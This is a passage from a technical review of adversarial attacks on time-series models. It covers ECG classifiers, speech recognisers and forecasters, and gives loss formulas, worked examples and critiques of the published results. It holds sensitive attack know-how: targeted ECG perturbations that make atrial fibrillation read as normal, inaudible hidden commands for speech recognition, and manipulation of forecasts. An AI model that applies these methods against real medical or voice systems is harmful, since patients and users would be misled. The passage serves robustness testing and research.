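The perturbations (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) have the same $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms. On a plotted heart trace, the first adds a zigzag and the second only moves the line up a little. The absolute differences between neighbouring values add up to 0.6 for the first perturbation and 0 for the second.

Small changes are easier to see in a plotted line than in an image. In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) drew two lists of numbers between −1 and 1, identical except for a few changes of 0.1, both as curves and as grey-scale images. The differences stood out more in the curves. They also cite studies in which people's rankings of similar curves agreed better with DTW than with Euclidean distance. But an attack with a soft-DTW penalty took 12.28 seconds of processor time per step, compared with 0.05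 seconds for the simpler measure they chose, the variance of the differences between neighbouring values.

### Penalties on jumps and bends

The sum of absolute steps, $\sum_i |\delta_{i+1}-\delta_i|$, is the total variation. A third measure sums the squared second differences, $\sum_i (\delta_{i-1}-2\delta_i+\delta_{i+1})^2$. The table shows all three measures for four short perturbations.

| Perturbation | Total variation | Variance of the steps | Sum of squared bends |
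|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.6 | 0.036 | 0.32 |
| Constant (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jump (0, 0, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.020 | 0.18 |
| Ramp (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Total variation is the same for a sudden jump as for a steady climb of the same height, so an attacker who minimises it can still produce square waves. The other two measures penalise a ramp less than a jump. The ECGadv paper says that zero variance in the steps means a constant shift, but any straight ramp has zero variance too. None of the three measures limits the size of the change, since a constant shift of 100 has no steps. ECGadv limits it by keeping the attacked trace at a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It uses the variance of the steps as the distance in a weighted sum with Carlini and Wagner's margin term, and reached its target 99.9% of the time.

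Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, which extends their conference paper of 2022, penalise both size and total variation:

$$\min_\delta\; -\mu\,\text{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\right) + \alpha\|\delta\|_2 + \lambda\sum_i|\delta_{i+1}-\delta_i|$$

They call the attack SGM, for smooth gradient method, and set all three weights to 1. The gradient of the divergence is zero at the clean input, so they start from a random perturbation. With this penalty, the starting perturbation also has to be large enough, because near the clean input the divergence grows with the square of the change, while total variation grows in proportion to it. For example, if a change of size $s$ lowers the first term by $5s^2$ and raises the penalty by $s$, gradient descent shrinks any starting perturbation smaller than 0.1 back to zero.

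They attacked one type of network, InceptionTime, on the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series. SGM succeeded about as often overall as BIM, the iterative version of FGSM, and usually with a smaller $L_2$ change. Without the smoothness term, the attack succeeded more often on almost every dataset. On the two datasets where they varied $\lambda$, the attack succeeded less often at larger values.

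The evidence that smooth changes are harder to notice is weaker. For the visual check, the researchers judged plotted examples themselves. In one example, SGM's perturbation had the largest $L_2$ size of all the attacks and was the only one they could not see. They also trained a small convolutional network to tell attacked series from clean ones, a task where guessing would be right half the time. The network was right 62.0% of the time for BIM, 56.5% for their attack without the smoothness term and 54.5% for SGM. Adding the smoothness term therefore lowered the detector's accuracy by only two percentage points, and the detector was too weak to provide much evidence about any of the attacks.

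Training on SGM examples cut the attack's success rate to zero on 72 of the 128 datasets, but those networks may not have become robust. If training reduces the reward in the example above from $5s^2$ to $0.5s^2$, the perturbation shrinks to zero from any starting value of $s$ below 1, where previously it did so only below 0.1. With the penalty weights fixed, the penalty can therefore stop the attack before it reaches perturbations that might fool the network. A tester should lower $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ and repeat the attack before treating a zero success rate as evidence of robustness.

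Not everyone agrees that smoother perturbations are less visible. In *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*, Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue that existing attacks produce low-frequency components, such as square waves, which people notice more easily. Both views can be right, because fine jitter stands out on a clean, slowly varying line but disappears in a noisy one, where a slow drift may be easier to see. The right penalty then depends on the series as well as the perturbation. Even for images there is no standard measure of smoothness, according to *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which proposes smoothing a perturbation and measuring how much it changes.

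### Heart traces that are smooth by construction

PGD's sign steps push most values to the edge of the budget, so the perturbation tends to jump between $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$. On a heart trace this leaves square waves that no heart would produce. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, avoid them without a penalty. Their attacker optimises a hidden list of numbers $\theta$ and adds a smoothed version of it to the trace:

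$$x+\delta = x + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\theta * K_j$$

Each $K_j$ is a bell-shaped set of weights that replaces every value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The attack uses five widths, from 5 to 19 time steps, and averages the results. The narrowest has weights of about 0.05, 0.24, 0.40, 0.24 and 0.05. It leaves a constant change of 0.1 unchanged but shrinks a zigzag between 0.1 and −0.1 to an amplitude of about 0.002. The attack starts from an ordinary PGD perturbation and runs 40 more PGD steps on $\theta$. Since an average can't exceed the largest value in it, the budget on $\theta$ also limits the change to the trace.

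The network they attacked had won a 2017 competition to classify short single-lead recordings, like those from a smartwatch, as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm), other rhythms or noise. Its accuracy was 88%. The attack changed the answer for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. For atrial fibrillation, they used a targeted attack to make the network answer "normal rhythm", because a missed diagnosis raises the risk of a stroke.

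Two clinicians then compared 250 attacked traces with their originals. On average, they put 246.5 of the pairs in the same class, so the attack had rarely changed the trace's medical meaning. The DTW attacks lack this kind of evidence. (The paper also says that the network misdiagnosed 98.6% of the attacked signals, but that figure is the share of pairs that the clinicians put in the same class.)

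In a second test, the clinicians tried to pick the attacked trace from each pair. They were right for 95% of 100 pairs made with PGD and for 62% of 100 pairs made with the smooth attack. Smoothing clearly helped, but the paper's claim that cardiologists could not distinguish the traces is too strong. If both clinicians had guessed on all 100 smooth-attack pairs, they would have got 124 or more of the 200 answers right less than once in a thousand tries. The heart-rhythm specialist did slightly better than the other clinician, at 65% to 59%.

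Variations on a successful attack also fooled the network. Han and colleagues made 1,000 new traces by adding random noise to one attacked trace and smoothing it again, and the network got all of them wrong. They could also make a successful attack by joining the left half of one attacked trace to the right half of another where the two crossed. *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*.

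### A second network as the judge

Instead of writing down what looks natural, an attacker can train a network to recognise attacked series and add its verdict to the loss. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, minimise

$$-\text{CE}(x+\delta,\ y) + \alpha\log D(x+\delta)$$

where $D$ is the detector's probability that the series has been tampered with. They train the detector on strong attacks first, since these are easy to spot. They then weaken the attack by 20% and train again, and repeat this until the detector's accuracy falls to 90%. During the attack itself the detector stays fixed.

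Like the gradient of cross-entropy on a true label, the gradient of $\log D$ nearly vanishes when the detector assigns a probability close to 1 that the input is an attack, which is when the attacker needs the gradient most. At $D = 0.99$, the gradient of $\log D$ with respect to the detector's logit is 0.01, whereas the gradient of $-\log(1-D)$ is 0.99.

The weight $\alpha$ needs tuning, and Sokerin and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 100. Their alternative drops $\alpha$, and the attacker instead maximises the harmonic mean $2ab/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the cross-entropy and $b$ is $-\log D$. The harmonic mean is more sensitive to the smaller term. If $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, a small increase in $b$ raises it nine times as much as the same increase in $a$.

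They tested the attacks on six datasets and four types of network. The table gives average error scores for the attacked classifier and for the detector. Each score is 1 minus the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, so 0 means no errors. Higher is better for the attacker on both scores.

| Attack | Classifier's error | Detector's error |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 |
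| SGM (Pialla and colleagues) | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| Weighted sum with the detector | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| Harmonic mean with the detector | 0.819 | 0.800 |

The detector caught most plain attacks but few of the concealed ones, and concealment made the attacks modestly weaker. But the same detector seems to both guide and score the attack, so the right-hand column mainly shows that an attacker can fool two networks at once. A fairer test would train a new detector on the concealed examples. The weighted sum's best result also came from 24 combinations of settings, compared with four for iterative FGSM.

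The published update doesn't limit distance either, so a value can move by 2 over 40 steps of 0.05. Only the detector limits the change, and it was trained only on plain attacks. Sokerin and colleagues describe the results as hard for a person to detect, but they support this with plots rather than a viewing test. Their method also worked poorly with SimBA, an attack that tries random changes without using gradients, because the detector could not learn a regular pattern from those changes.

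### Scoring a whole transcript

A speech recogniser returns a sentence, so the attacker has no single logit to raise or lower. Untargeted attacks are also of little use, because an error such as writing "sentense" for "sentence" gains the attacker nothing. Attacks on speech therefore nearly always target a chosen transcript.

DeepSpeech, the recogniser in the best-known of these attacks, splits a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, it gives a probability to every letter, the space and a blank symbol that stands for no letter. To turn a string of frame labels into text, it merges repeated labels and then deletes the blanks. Many strings, called alignments, give the same text, because a speaker may stretch any sound.

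The CTC loss (connectionist temporal classification) adds up the probabilities of all of them:

$$\text{CTC}(x,\ t) = -\log\sum_{\pi}\prod_i p^{\,i}_{\pi_i}(x)$$

Here $\pi$ runs over every alignment that gives the target text $t$, and $p^{\,i}_{\pi_i}$ is the probability of that alignment's label in frame $i$. Suppose there are three frames, and the probabilities of a, b and blank are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) in the first, (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) in the second and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) in the third. Five alignments give the text "ab":

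| Alignment | Probability |
|---|---|
| a, a, b | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
| a, b, b | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
| a, b, blank | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036 |
| a, blank, b | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168 |
| blank, a, b | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 |
| Total | 0.519 |

The loss is $-\log 0.519 = 0.66$. Listing every alignment soon becomes impractical, since a ten-letter word without double letters has about $4 \times 10^{15}$ of them in one second of audio. But a program can compute the sum by filling in a table, much as for DTW, and the result has a gradient. The attacker doesn't have to decide in advance when each letter should occur.

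### Loudness in decibels

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, put the CTC loss into their usual weighted sum and added a hard limit on loudness:

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\text{CTC}(x+\delta,\ t) \quad\text{subject to}\quad 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|} \le \tau$$

The left side of the limit is the peak of the perturbation in decibels relative to the peak of the recording. Every 20 decibels is a factor of ten, so −20 dB means a tenth of the recording's peak and −40 dB means a hundredth. This is $L_\infty$ on a different scale and just as hard to minimise directly, so they solve the problem with a loose limit, then lower $\tau$ and repeat until they find no solution.

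They took 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and tried to get each transcribed as ten random wrong sentences. All 1,000 attacks produced the target sentence exactly. One attack took about an hour on a 2017 graphics card, but running ten together cut this to a few minutes per attack.

The CTC loss keeps pulling after the attack has succeeded. In the three-frame example, the most likely label in each frame already spells "ab", yet the loss is still 0.66 and falls further if the first frame becomes more certain of its a. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a margin for each frame:

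$$\sum_i c_i\max\left(\max_{k\ne\pi_i}p^{\,i}_k - p^{\,i}_{\pi_i},\ 0\right)$$

(The paper has the difference the other way round, which would reward the wrong letters.) This loss is zero for the example. It also gives each frame its own weight $c_i$, so one difficult letter doesn't force a large weight on the easy ones. But it needs a fixed alignment $\pi$, which the attacker gets by running the CTC attack first and reading off the alignment it produced.

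| Goal | Mean level | Peak, as a share of the recording's |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentence, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Random sentence, margin per frame | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Speech hidden in classical music | −20 dB | 10% |
| 50 characters per second, the maximum | −18 dB | 13% |
| Empty transcript | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

The margin more than halves the peak of the change, but these attacks are reliable only against a decoder that takes the most likely label in each frame. A beam-search decoder, which compares many alignments, often returns something close to the target but not identical to it.

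Making a speech recogniser transcribe speech as silence takes the smallest change to the audio. Carlini and Wagner suggest this is why long recordings are easier to attack than short ones, since the attacker can delete unwanted sounds and has fewer new ones to create. A single FGSM step could spoil a transcript but could not produce a chosen one, because the loss along that direction fell at first and then levelled off far above the value the attack needed.

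The peak level only roughly indicates what people hear. Carlini and Wagner compare −31 dB to the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. They invite readers to listen for themselves, but they ran no listening test. A loud word may cover a hiss that is easy to hear in the pause that follows, and the formula treats both moments the same way.

### Hiding under louder sounds

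In silence, people hear a tone only if it exceeds a certain level, which varies with pitch. A loud tone raises this threshold for other tones near it in pitch, an effect called masking. *Dompteur* (2021) illustrates masking with a 1 kHz tone that makes neighbouring frequencies inaudible even at levels well above their usual threshold. MP3 files are small partly because the encoder drops sounds that masking would hide.

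Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, put the perturbation where an MP3 encoder would discard sound. They split the recording into short windows, compute a threshold $H$ for each frequency in each window, and measure the perturbation's level $D$ there. They add a slack $\lambda$ in decibels to the remaining margin, $H - D$, set negative results to zero, and rescale to between 0 and 1. They then multiply the gradient by both this result and the rescaled thresholds.

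For example, suppose two frequencies have thresholds of 40 and 20 dB, and the perturbation has reached 30 and 45 dB. With no slack, the first has 10 dB of room and can still change. The second is 25 dB over its threshold, so its gradient becomes zero, which stops the perturbation at that frequency from growing but doesn't reduce it.

Their target was Kaldi, a research toolkit in which a network scores the sounds in each frame and a search then finds the words. The classification term is the cross-entropy between the network's output and a target sequence of sounds. They time this sequence with a standard tool that aligns text with a recording. At a slack of 20 dB, this timing cut the word error rate from 64% to 36%.

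The word error rate here counts mistakes against the attacker's target, so lower is better for the attacker. It can exceed 100% because extra words count too. These are the results for speech after 500 steps:

| Slack above the hearing threshold | Word error rate | Average excess over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.1% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB |
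| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.05 dB |

The abstract reports success in up to 98% of cases, but that figure is for speech with up to 5,000 steps and 40 dB of slack, which leaves the perturbation far from inaudible. Attacks can also succeed under strict thresholds given enough steps, since 91 of 100 attacks on music succeeded with no slack. Even then, some of the perturbation is above the threshold, partly because changing one frequency also affects neighbouring ones.

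Schönherr and colleagues ran two listening tests, both with headphones in a soundproof room. In the first, 22 people typed out what they heard. Their word error rate was 12.59% for original clips and 12.61% for attacked ones, and nobody made out the hidden command. People can follow a sentence through audible noise, though, so these results don't show that the attacked clips sounded normal.

In the second test, 30 people compared versions of the same clip with the original and rated them from 0 to 100. The analysis included 27 of these listeners. Clips made with hearing thresholds scored significantly better than clips made without them, but listeners usually still rated the original higher. For one recording of birdsong, however, the attacked versions often scored about as well as the original. Music also hid the changes better than speech did. The test is stricter than real life, because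 a victim has no original to compare with.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, turned the thresholds into a true penalty. Their attack has two stages:

1. Find a perturbation that produces the target transcript, with a limit only on its peak, and tighten the limit after each success.
2. Starting from that perturbation, minimise the classification term plus a penalty on whatever exceeds the hearing threshold.

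$$\min_\delta\; L(x+\delta,\ t) + \alpha\sum_k\max\left(D_k - H_k,\ 0\right)$$

For the two frequencies above, the penalty is 0 + 25, and its gradient lowers the second one instead of holding it fixed. The weight $\alpha$ rises while the attack is succeeding and falls when it fails. Splitting the optimization helps because the penalty would otherwise interfere with the classification term before the attack had found any solution. Qin and colleagues tested the results on human listeners and describe them as effectively imperceptible, and every attack still reached its target.

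### Newer recognisers and playback through the air

All of these speech results come from recognisers in use by 2019, so a tester would have to measure again how loud a perturbation must be to fool a speech model of 2025 or 2026, and how often an attack would succeed. The hearing thresholds still apply because they describe the human ear. The CTC loss still suits any model trained with CTC, but a model that generates its transcript one token at a time needs the cross-entropy of each target token instead.

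Playback is a separate obstacle, even for the older systems. Carlini and Wagner's examples stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone. Schönherr and colleagues fed their files straight into the recogniser and left playback for later. When they encoded the attacked files as MP3s, the target transcript was distorted, but the original was not restored.

An attacker can prepare for such damage by averaging the loss over many versions of it:

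$$\min_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_{h}\left[L\left(h(x+\delta),\ t\right)\right] + \text{a penalty on } \delta$$

Each $h$ is one possible distortion, such as added noise or the echo of a particular room. Carlini and Wagner used this method to make a perturbation survive random noise, which made it about 10 dB louder. Making it survive MP3 compression required a different method and made it about 15 dB louder. With those increases, a perturbation that started at −31 dB would peak at roughly 9% or 16% of the recording's peak.

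*Imperio* (2019) applies the method to playback by sampling simulated room echoes at each stage of the optimisation, so the attacker needn't know the actual room. It also uses the hearing thresholds of Schönherr and colleagues. Qin and colleagues also averaged over rooms, but tested the results only in simulated ones. *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (2023) describes Qin and colleagues' examples as robust enough to play over the air, which simulated tests alone can't establish.

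ECGadv considers an attacker who can't edit a heart monitor's recording and instead sends an electromagnetic signal into the device while it measures. The attacker doesn't know when the recording starts, so the loss averages over time shifts of the perturbation. The monitor also filters out slow drift and power-supply hum, so the attack removes those frequencies from the perturbation before adding it. Chen and colleagues had no patient simulator, so they tested the attack by shifting and filtering the signals in software rather than on a real monitor, and reported a success rate of 99.64%.

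## Forecasts and sliding windows

A forecasting model predicts numbers, so an attacker has no wrong class to aim for. For example, a model might use the last 96 hours of electricity demand to predict the next 96. Nearly all of its predictions will be slightly off even without an attack, so the attacker needs a loss that measures how far off they are, or how close they come to a forecast the attacker would prefer. Budgets and distance penalties work as they do for classifiers.

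In the table, $f_h$ is the attacked forecast for step $h$ of $H$, $y_h$ is the value that later occurs, and $t_h$ is a false value the attacker has chosen.

| Loss | Formula to minimise | Harm it models |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $-\frac{1}{H}\sum_h (f_h-y_h)^2$ | a few very large errors, such as a missed demand peak |
| Absolute error | $-\frac{1}{H}\sum_h \lvert f_h-y_h\rvert$ | errors whose cost grows in proportion to their size |
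| Direction | $-\lambda\sum_h f_h$, with $\lambda=+1$ for up and $-1$ for down | a forecast that is too high or too low, so that a utility buys too much or too little power |
| Distance to a false forecast | $\frac{1}{H}\sum_h (f_h-t_h)^2$ | a specific wrong decision, such as selling a stock that is about to rise |

Suppose a forecast is off by 4 in one hour and by 1 in the next, and the attacker can add 1 to either error. Under squared error, increasing the larger error raises the loss by 25 − 16 = 9, while increasing the smaller one raises it by 4 − 1 = 3, so the attack concentrates on the hour with the larger error. Under absolute error, either choice raises the loss by 1. If the forecast is a single number, the first three losses give the same FGSM step whenever they push the forecast in the same direction, because FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, not its magnitude.

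To use the directional loss, an attacker must choose whether to push the forecast up or down. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) describes ADJM, an attack on wind-power forecasts that trains one small classifier to choose the direction and another to decide which inputs are worth attacking.

### The true future or the clean forecast

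The first two losses require the true future values, which are available when testing on historical data but not when attacking a live system. In a live attack, the attacker usually substitutes the model's forecast on the unperturbed input and pushes the new forecast away from it.

Maximizing the forecast's error and moving it away from the clean forecast are different goals. Suppose the clean forecast is 100, the true value will be 110, and the attacker can move the forecast by 15 either way. An attacker who knows the true value pushes the forecast down to 85, for an error of 25. For an attacker who only wants to move the forecast away from 100, 85 and 115 are equally good, but 115 has an error of 5, half the original error of 10. Like the KL divergence, the squared distance from the clean forecast also has a zero gradient at the start, so a random starting point may decide which way the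 attack goes. The difference between the goals matters less for strong attacks. If the attacker can move the forecast by 100, the two directions give errors of 110 and 90.

In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the clean forecast as the reference in attacks on six foundation models, which are forecasters pretrained on many kinds of series and applied to new ones without further training. They score an untargeted attack by the relative rise in error, so 0.5 means the error grew by half. Their published algorithm also measures this error from the clean forecast, which would make the original error zero and the score meaningless. The reported scores must use the true future values instead, because one of them is −0.01, and an error that starts at zero can't fall.

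The table gives the range of scores over eight datasets, including electricity use, road traffic, weather and births. SimBA tries random changes and needs only the model's output.

| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.6 to 48.8 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | not run | 0.05 to 1.11 |
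| TabPFN-TS | not run | 0.52 to 2.50 |

TimesFM was among the most accurate of the six models on clean data and by far the most vulnerable to gradient attacks. TimeMoE looks robust to PGD, but SimBA did more damage on all eight datasets even though it uses less information. This is a symptom of gradient masking, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gate that routes inputs between TimeMoE's subnetworks disrupts the gradient. Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort values into bins and treat the bins as tokens, so the gradient doesn't reach the input. Their scores therefore come from weaker attacks and may overstate their robustness. ZOO, the other gradient-free attack, was even weaker than SimBA, but it had only 500 queries. A full gradient estimate for an input of 128 values takes at least 129 queries, so ZOO could make at most three.

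Zhang and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, which is hard to accept. Their scores average over budgets of 0.25 to 1 and over attacks that change between a quarter and all of the input values. They multiply the budget by the variance of the input, so if a series has a standard deviation of 1, the attacker can move each value by up to 0.25 standard deviations at the smallest budget and 1 at the largest. But variance scales with the square of the units, so the same budget allows a much larger relative change in some series than in others. With a standard deviation of 10, a budget of 0.25 allows a change of 25, or 2.5 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it allows only 0.025 standard deviations. Unless Zhang and colleagues standardised every series first, the scores can't be compared between datasets, though models can still be compared on the same dataset.

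They also report that under PGD, lengthening the input from 128 to 512 values raised the error more than sevenfold. The attacker changed half of the input, so the longer input also had four times as many altered values. A fairer comparison would have kept that number fixed. The most recent values had the most influence on the forecast, so attacks limited to part of the input changed those values.

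### Aiming at a false forecast

For targeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues build the false forecast from the clean one, $\hat f_h$:

$$t_h = a\,\hat f_h + c(h)$$

The factor $a$ stretches or flips the forecast, and $c(h)$ adds a drift or shifts part of it. A targeted attack's score is the share of the distance to the false forecast that it closed, so 1 means an exact match and 0 means no progress. These are the PGD scores, averaged over datasets and budgets:

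| False forecast | (10, 12, 14) becomes | TimesFM | Moirai | TimeMoE | UniTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved ($a=0.5$) | (5, 6, 7) | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.13 | −0.76 |
| Doubled ($a=2$) | (20, 24, 28) | 0.62 | 0.32 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Flipped ($a=-1$) | (−10, −12, −14) | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Drift ($c=0.05h$) | (10.05, 12.1, 14.15) | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.15 | −0.17 |
| Last part shifted | (10, 12, 19) | 0.29 | 0.01 | −3.76 | −6.16 |

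(A flip about zero turns demand negative, so for many series a flip about the average would make a more believable target.)

Zhang and colleagues conclude that changing the whole shape of a forecast is easier than changing one part. The scores exaggerate the difference. When an attack only needs to shift the last quarter of a forecast, the rest already matches the target, and the scores heavily penalize any disturbance there.

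The negative scores are a bigger problem, because an attacker can always score 0 by leaving the input unchanged. A score of −6.16 therefore indicates a failed attack and is little evidence of UniTS's robustness. SimBA also scored −5.07 on UniTS for the same target, even though it accepts a step only if its loss falls, so the score must have measured something other than that loss. A tester can avoid negative scores by keeping the best input found so far, judged by the measure reported in the results.

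### Forecasters that return a distribution

Some forecasters return a probability distribution for the next value instead of a single number. To predict further ahead, the forecaster draws a value from that distribution, feeds it back in as if it had been observed, and repeats. Thousands of such runs give a sample of possible futures.

Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, attack an average over these futures. The attacker picks a statistic $\chi$ of the future $Y$, such as the return on a stock after ten days, and a false value $t$ for its average:

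$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\| + c\cdot\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\chi(Y)\right]-t\right)^2$$

They try several values of $c$ and keep a result that fits the distance limit. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) formulates the same attack with the distance limit as a hard constraint, without $c$.

No formula gives the average exactly, so the attacker has to estimate its gradient from samples. There are two standard ways to do this. The score-function estimator weights each sampled future by how much the perturbation would change its probability $q$:

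$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}[\chi(Y)] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\chi(y^n)\,\nabla_\delta\log q(y^n\,|\,x+\delta)$$

The reparametrisation estimator draws the random numbers $\eta_h$ first and writes each value as

$$y_h = \mu_h + \sigma_h\eta_h$$

where $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation that the network predicts. With $\eta_h$ fixed, each sampled future is an ordinary function of the input, and backpropagation can differentiate it, including the steps where one sampled value feeds into the next.

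Suppose the next value has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, each unit of perturbation raises the mean by 2, and $\chi$ is the value itself. The correct gradient is then 2. Two draws with $\eta=1$ and $\eta=-1$ give values of 11 and 9. Reparametrisation gives a gradient of 2 for both, while the score function gives 11 × 1 × 2 = 22 and 9 × (−1) × 2 = −18. These also average to 2, but single estimates have a standard deviation of about 20, so it takes 10,000 samples to reduce the error to about 0.2. If the mean of 10 were first subtracted from each value, the score function would also give 2 for both draws. The published estimator has no such correction, so the comparison makes the score function look worse than it needs to.

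Reparametrisation requires a distribution that can be written in this form and a $\chi$ that changes smoothly. One statistic in the paper, whether a stock's price ever reaches a given level, is 0 or 1 for each sampled future. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so only the score function works.

Dang-Nhu and colleagues tested both estimators on American share prices from the 1990s, with a model that used 241 daily prices to predict the next ten. They measured each change relative to the price. With a budget of 0.1, which allows a change of 10% to one price or 1% to each of 100 prices, reparametrisation changed the decision to the desired "buy" or "sell" in 16% more cases than the score function did. They also attacked forecasts of household electricity use, trying to raise or lower the value 18 hours ahead by half. With reparametrisation and a budget of 1.0, the forecast fell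 by at least 20% for 70% of the inputs. The attacked forecasts often followed the original for the first few hours and dropped later, as expected when the loss refers only to hour 18.

In another test, attacks with a budget of only 0.016 made a trading strategy lose money. The false value $t$ was the true future return reflected around the market average, so that the best shares would look worst. Because calculating $t$ requires knowing future prices, the result is a useful worst case for the model but doesn't show what a market manipulator could do.

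### One reading in many windows

A deployed forecaster runs again whenever a new reading arrives. If its input holds 96 readings, each reading appears in 96 successive windows, moving from the newest position to the oldest. The attacks so far treat each window as a separate input, so they might raise Monday's noon reading for one forecast and lower it for the next. An attacker who tampers with a meter or a database cannot do this, because the reading has only one value at a time.

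Su and colleagues require a single change $p_t$ for each timestamp $t$, which they call a temporally unified perturbation. The attack loss is then the negative of the forecast error $E_i$ added up over all windows $i$, and the gradient for one timestamp is a sum over the windows that contain it:

$$g_t = \sum_{i\,:\,t\,\in\,\text{window } i}\frac{\partial E_i}{\partial v_t}, \qquad p_t \leftarrow \text{clip}\left(p_t+\alpha\,|v_t|\,\text{sign}(g_t)\right)$$

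Here $v_t$ is the reading, and the clip keeps $p_t$ within 10% of it. (The published update has $v_t$ in place of $|v_t|$, which would reverse the step for negative readings.)

Suppose three windows contain a reading of 50, and their errors have gradients of +0.5, −0.2 and +0.1 with respect to it. Separate attacks would raise the reading in the first and third windows and lower it in the second, eventually to 55, 45 and 55. The gradients sum to +0.4, so the unified attack raises the reading in all three. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the first step takes it to 50.5. This slightly improves the second window's forecast, but worsens the other two by more in total. The sizes of the gradients matter as well as their signs. If the third gradient were −0.1, two of the three would be negative, but the sum would still be +0.2 and the attack would still raise the reading.

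This takes no more computation than an ordinary iterative attack, since one backward pass per window gives the gradients for all its readings and the program only has to add them up. The full method, MI-TGAM, also uses momentum.

Su and colleagues tested it on readings from electricity transformers (ETT), electricity consumption and road traffic. They attacked four networks of different designs, each with 96-step inputs and forecasts, using ten iterations and changing each reading by at most 10%. To make earlier attacks meet the same constraint, they computed a separate perturbation for each window and then picked one of the conflicting changes at random for each timestamp. The table shows the average rise in mean squared error. MI-FGSM is iterative FGSM with momentum, and "transferred" means that the attacker computed the changes on a different network.

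| Dataset | MI-FGSM, random pick | MI-TGAM | MI-FGSM, transferred | MI-TGAM, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | 6.4% | 10.9% | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Electricity | 8.4% | 25.7% | 4.1% | 8.0% |
| Traffic | 3.1% | 9.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

Picking one of the conflicting changes at random is a weak way to adapt the older attacks, because it uses only one window's information about each reading. Averaging the changes would have been a fairer baseline. Differences of a few points also call for caution, because on the traffic data nearly every attack computed on another network lowered the error of SegRNN, one of the four networks, by 1% to 4%.

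The drawback of the constraint is easiest to see on the traffic data with a network called TimesNet, where Su and colleagues ran the attacks with and without the constraint. ATSG is FGSM with absolute error instead of squared error.

| Attack | Separate change for each window | One shared change |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, squared error | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| ATSG, absolute error | 103.7% | 3.2% |
| ADJM, direction | 105.3% | 1.2% |
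| PGD, squared error | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| MI-TGAM | 15.5% | 15.5% |

A tester who attacks each window separately would conclude that small changes can double the error. MI-TGAM, the best attack that kept its changes consistent across windows, raised the error by 15.5%. The true worst case lies somewhere between, since MI-TGAM may not have found the most harmful consistent change.

Absolute error did better than squared error in the first column, even though the table measures squared error. A single large step can spoil hours that were nearly right, and those hours contribute little to the squared-error gradient. The advantage disappeared with shared changes, and squared error was slightly ahead on the other two datasets, so these results don't settle which loss to use. PGD did poorly because its ten steps of 1% can move a value by only 10% in total, so a value that starts at −5% can't get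 past +5%, even though the budget allows +10%.

The unified attack still needs later readings, which an attacker who must alter each reading as it arrives does not have. The last window that contains a given reading ends 95 steps after it, and the loss compares that window's forecast with the next 96 steps. The method gives a tester a consistent worst case on recorded data, but someone tampering with a live meter would probably do less damage.

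### A classifier that watches a particle beam

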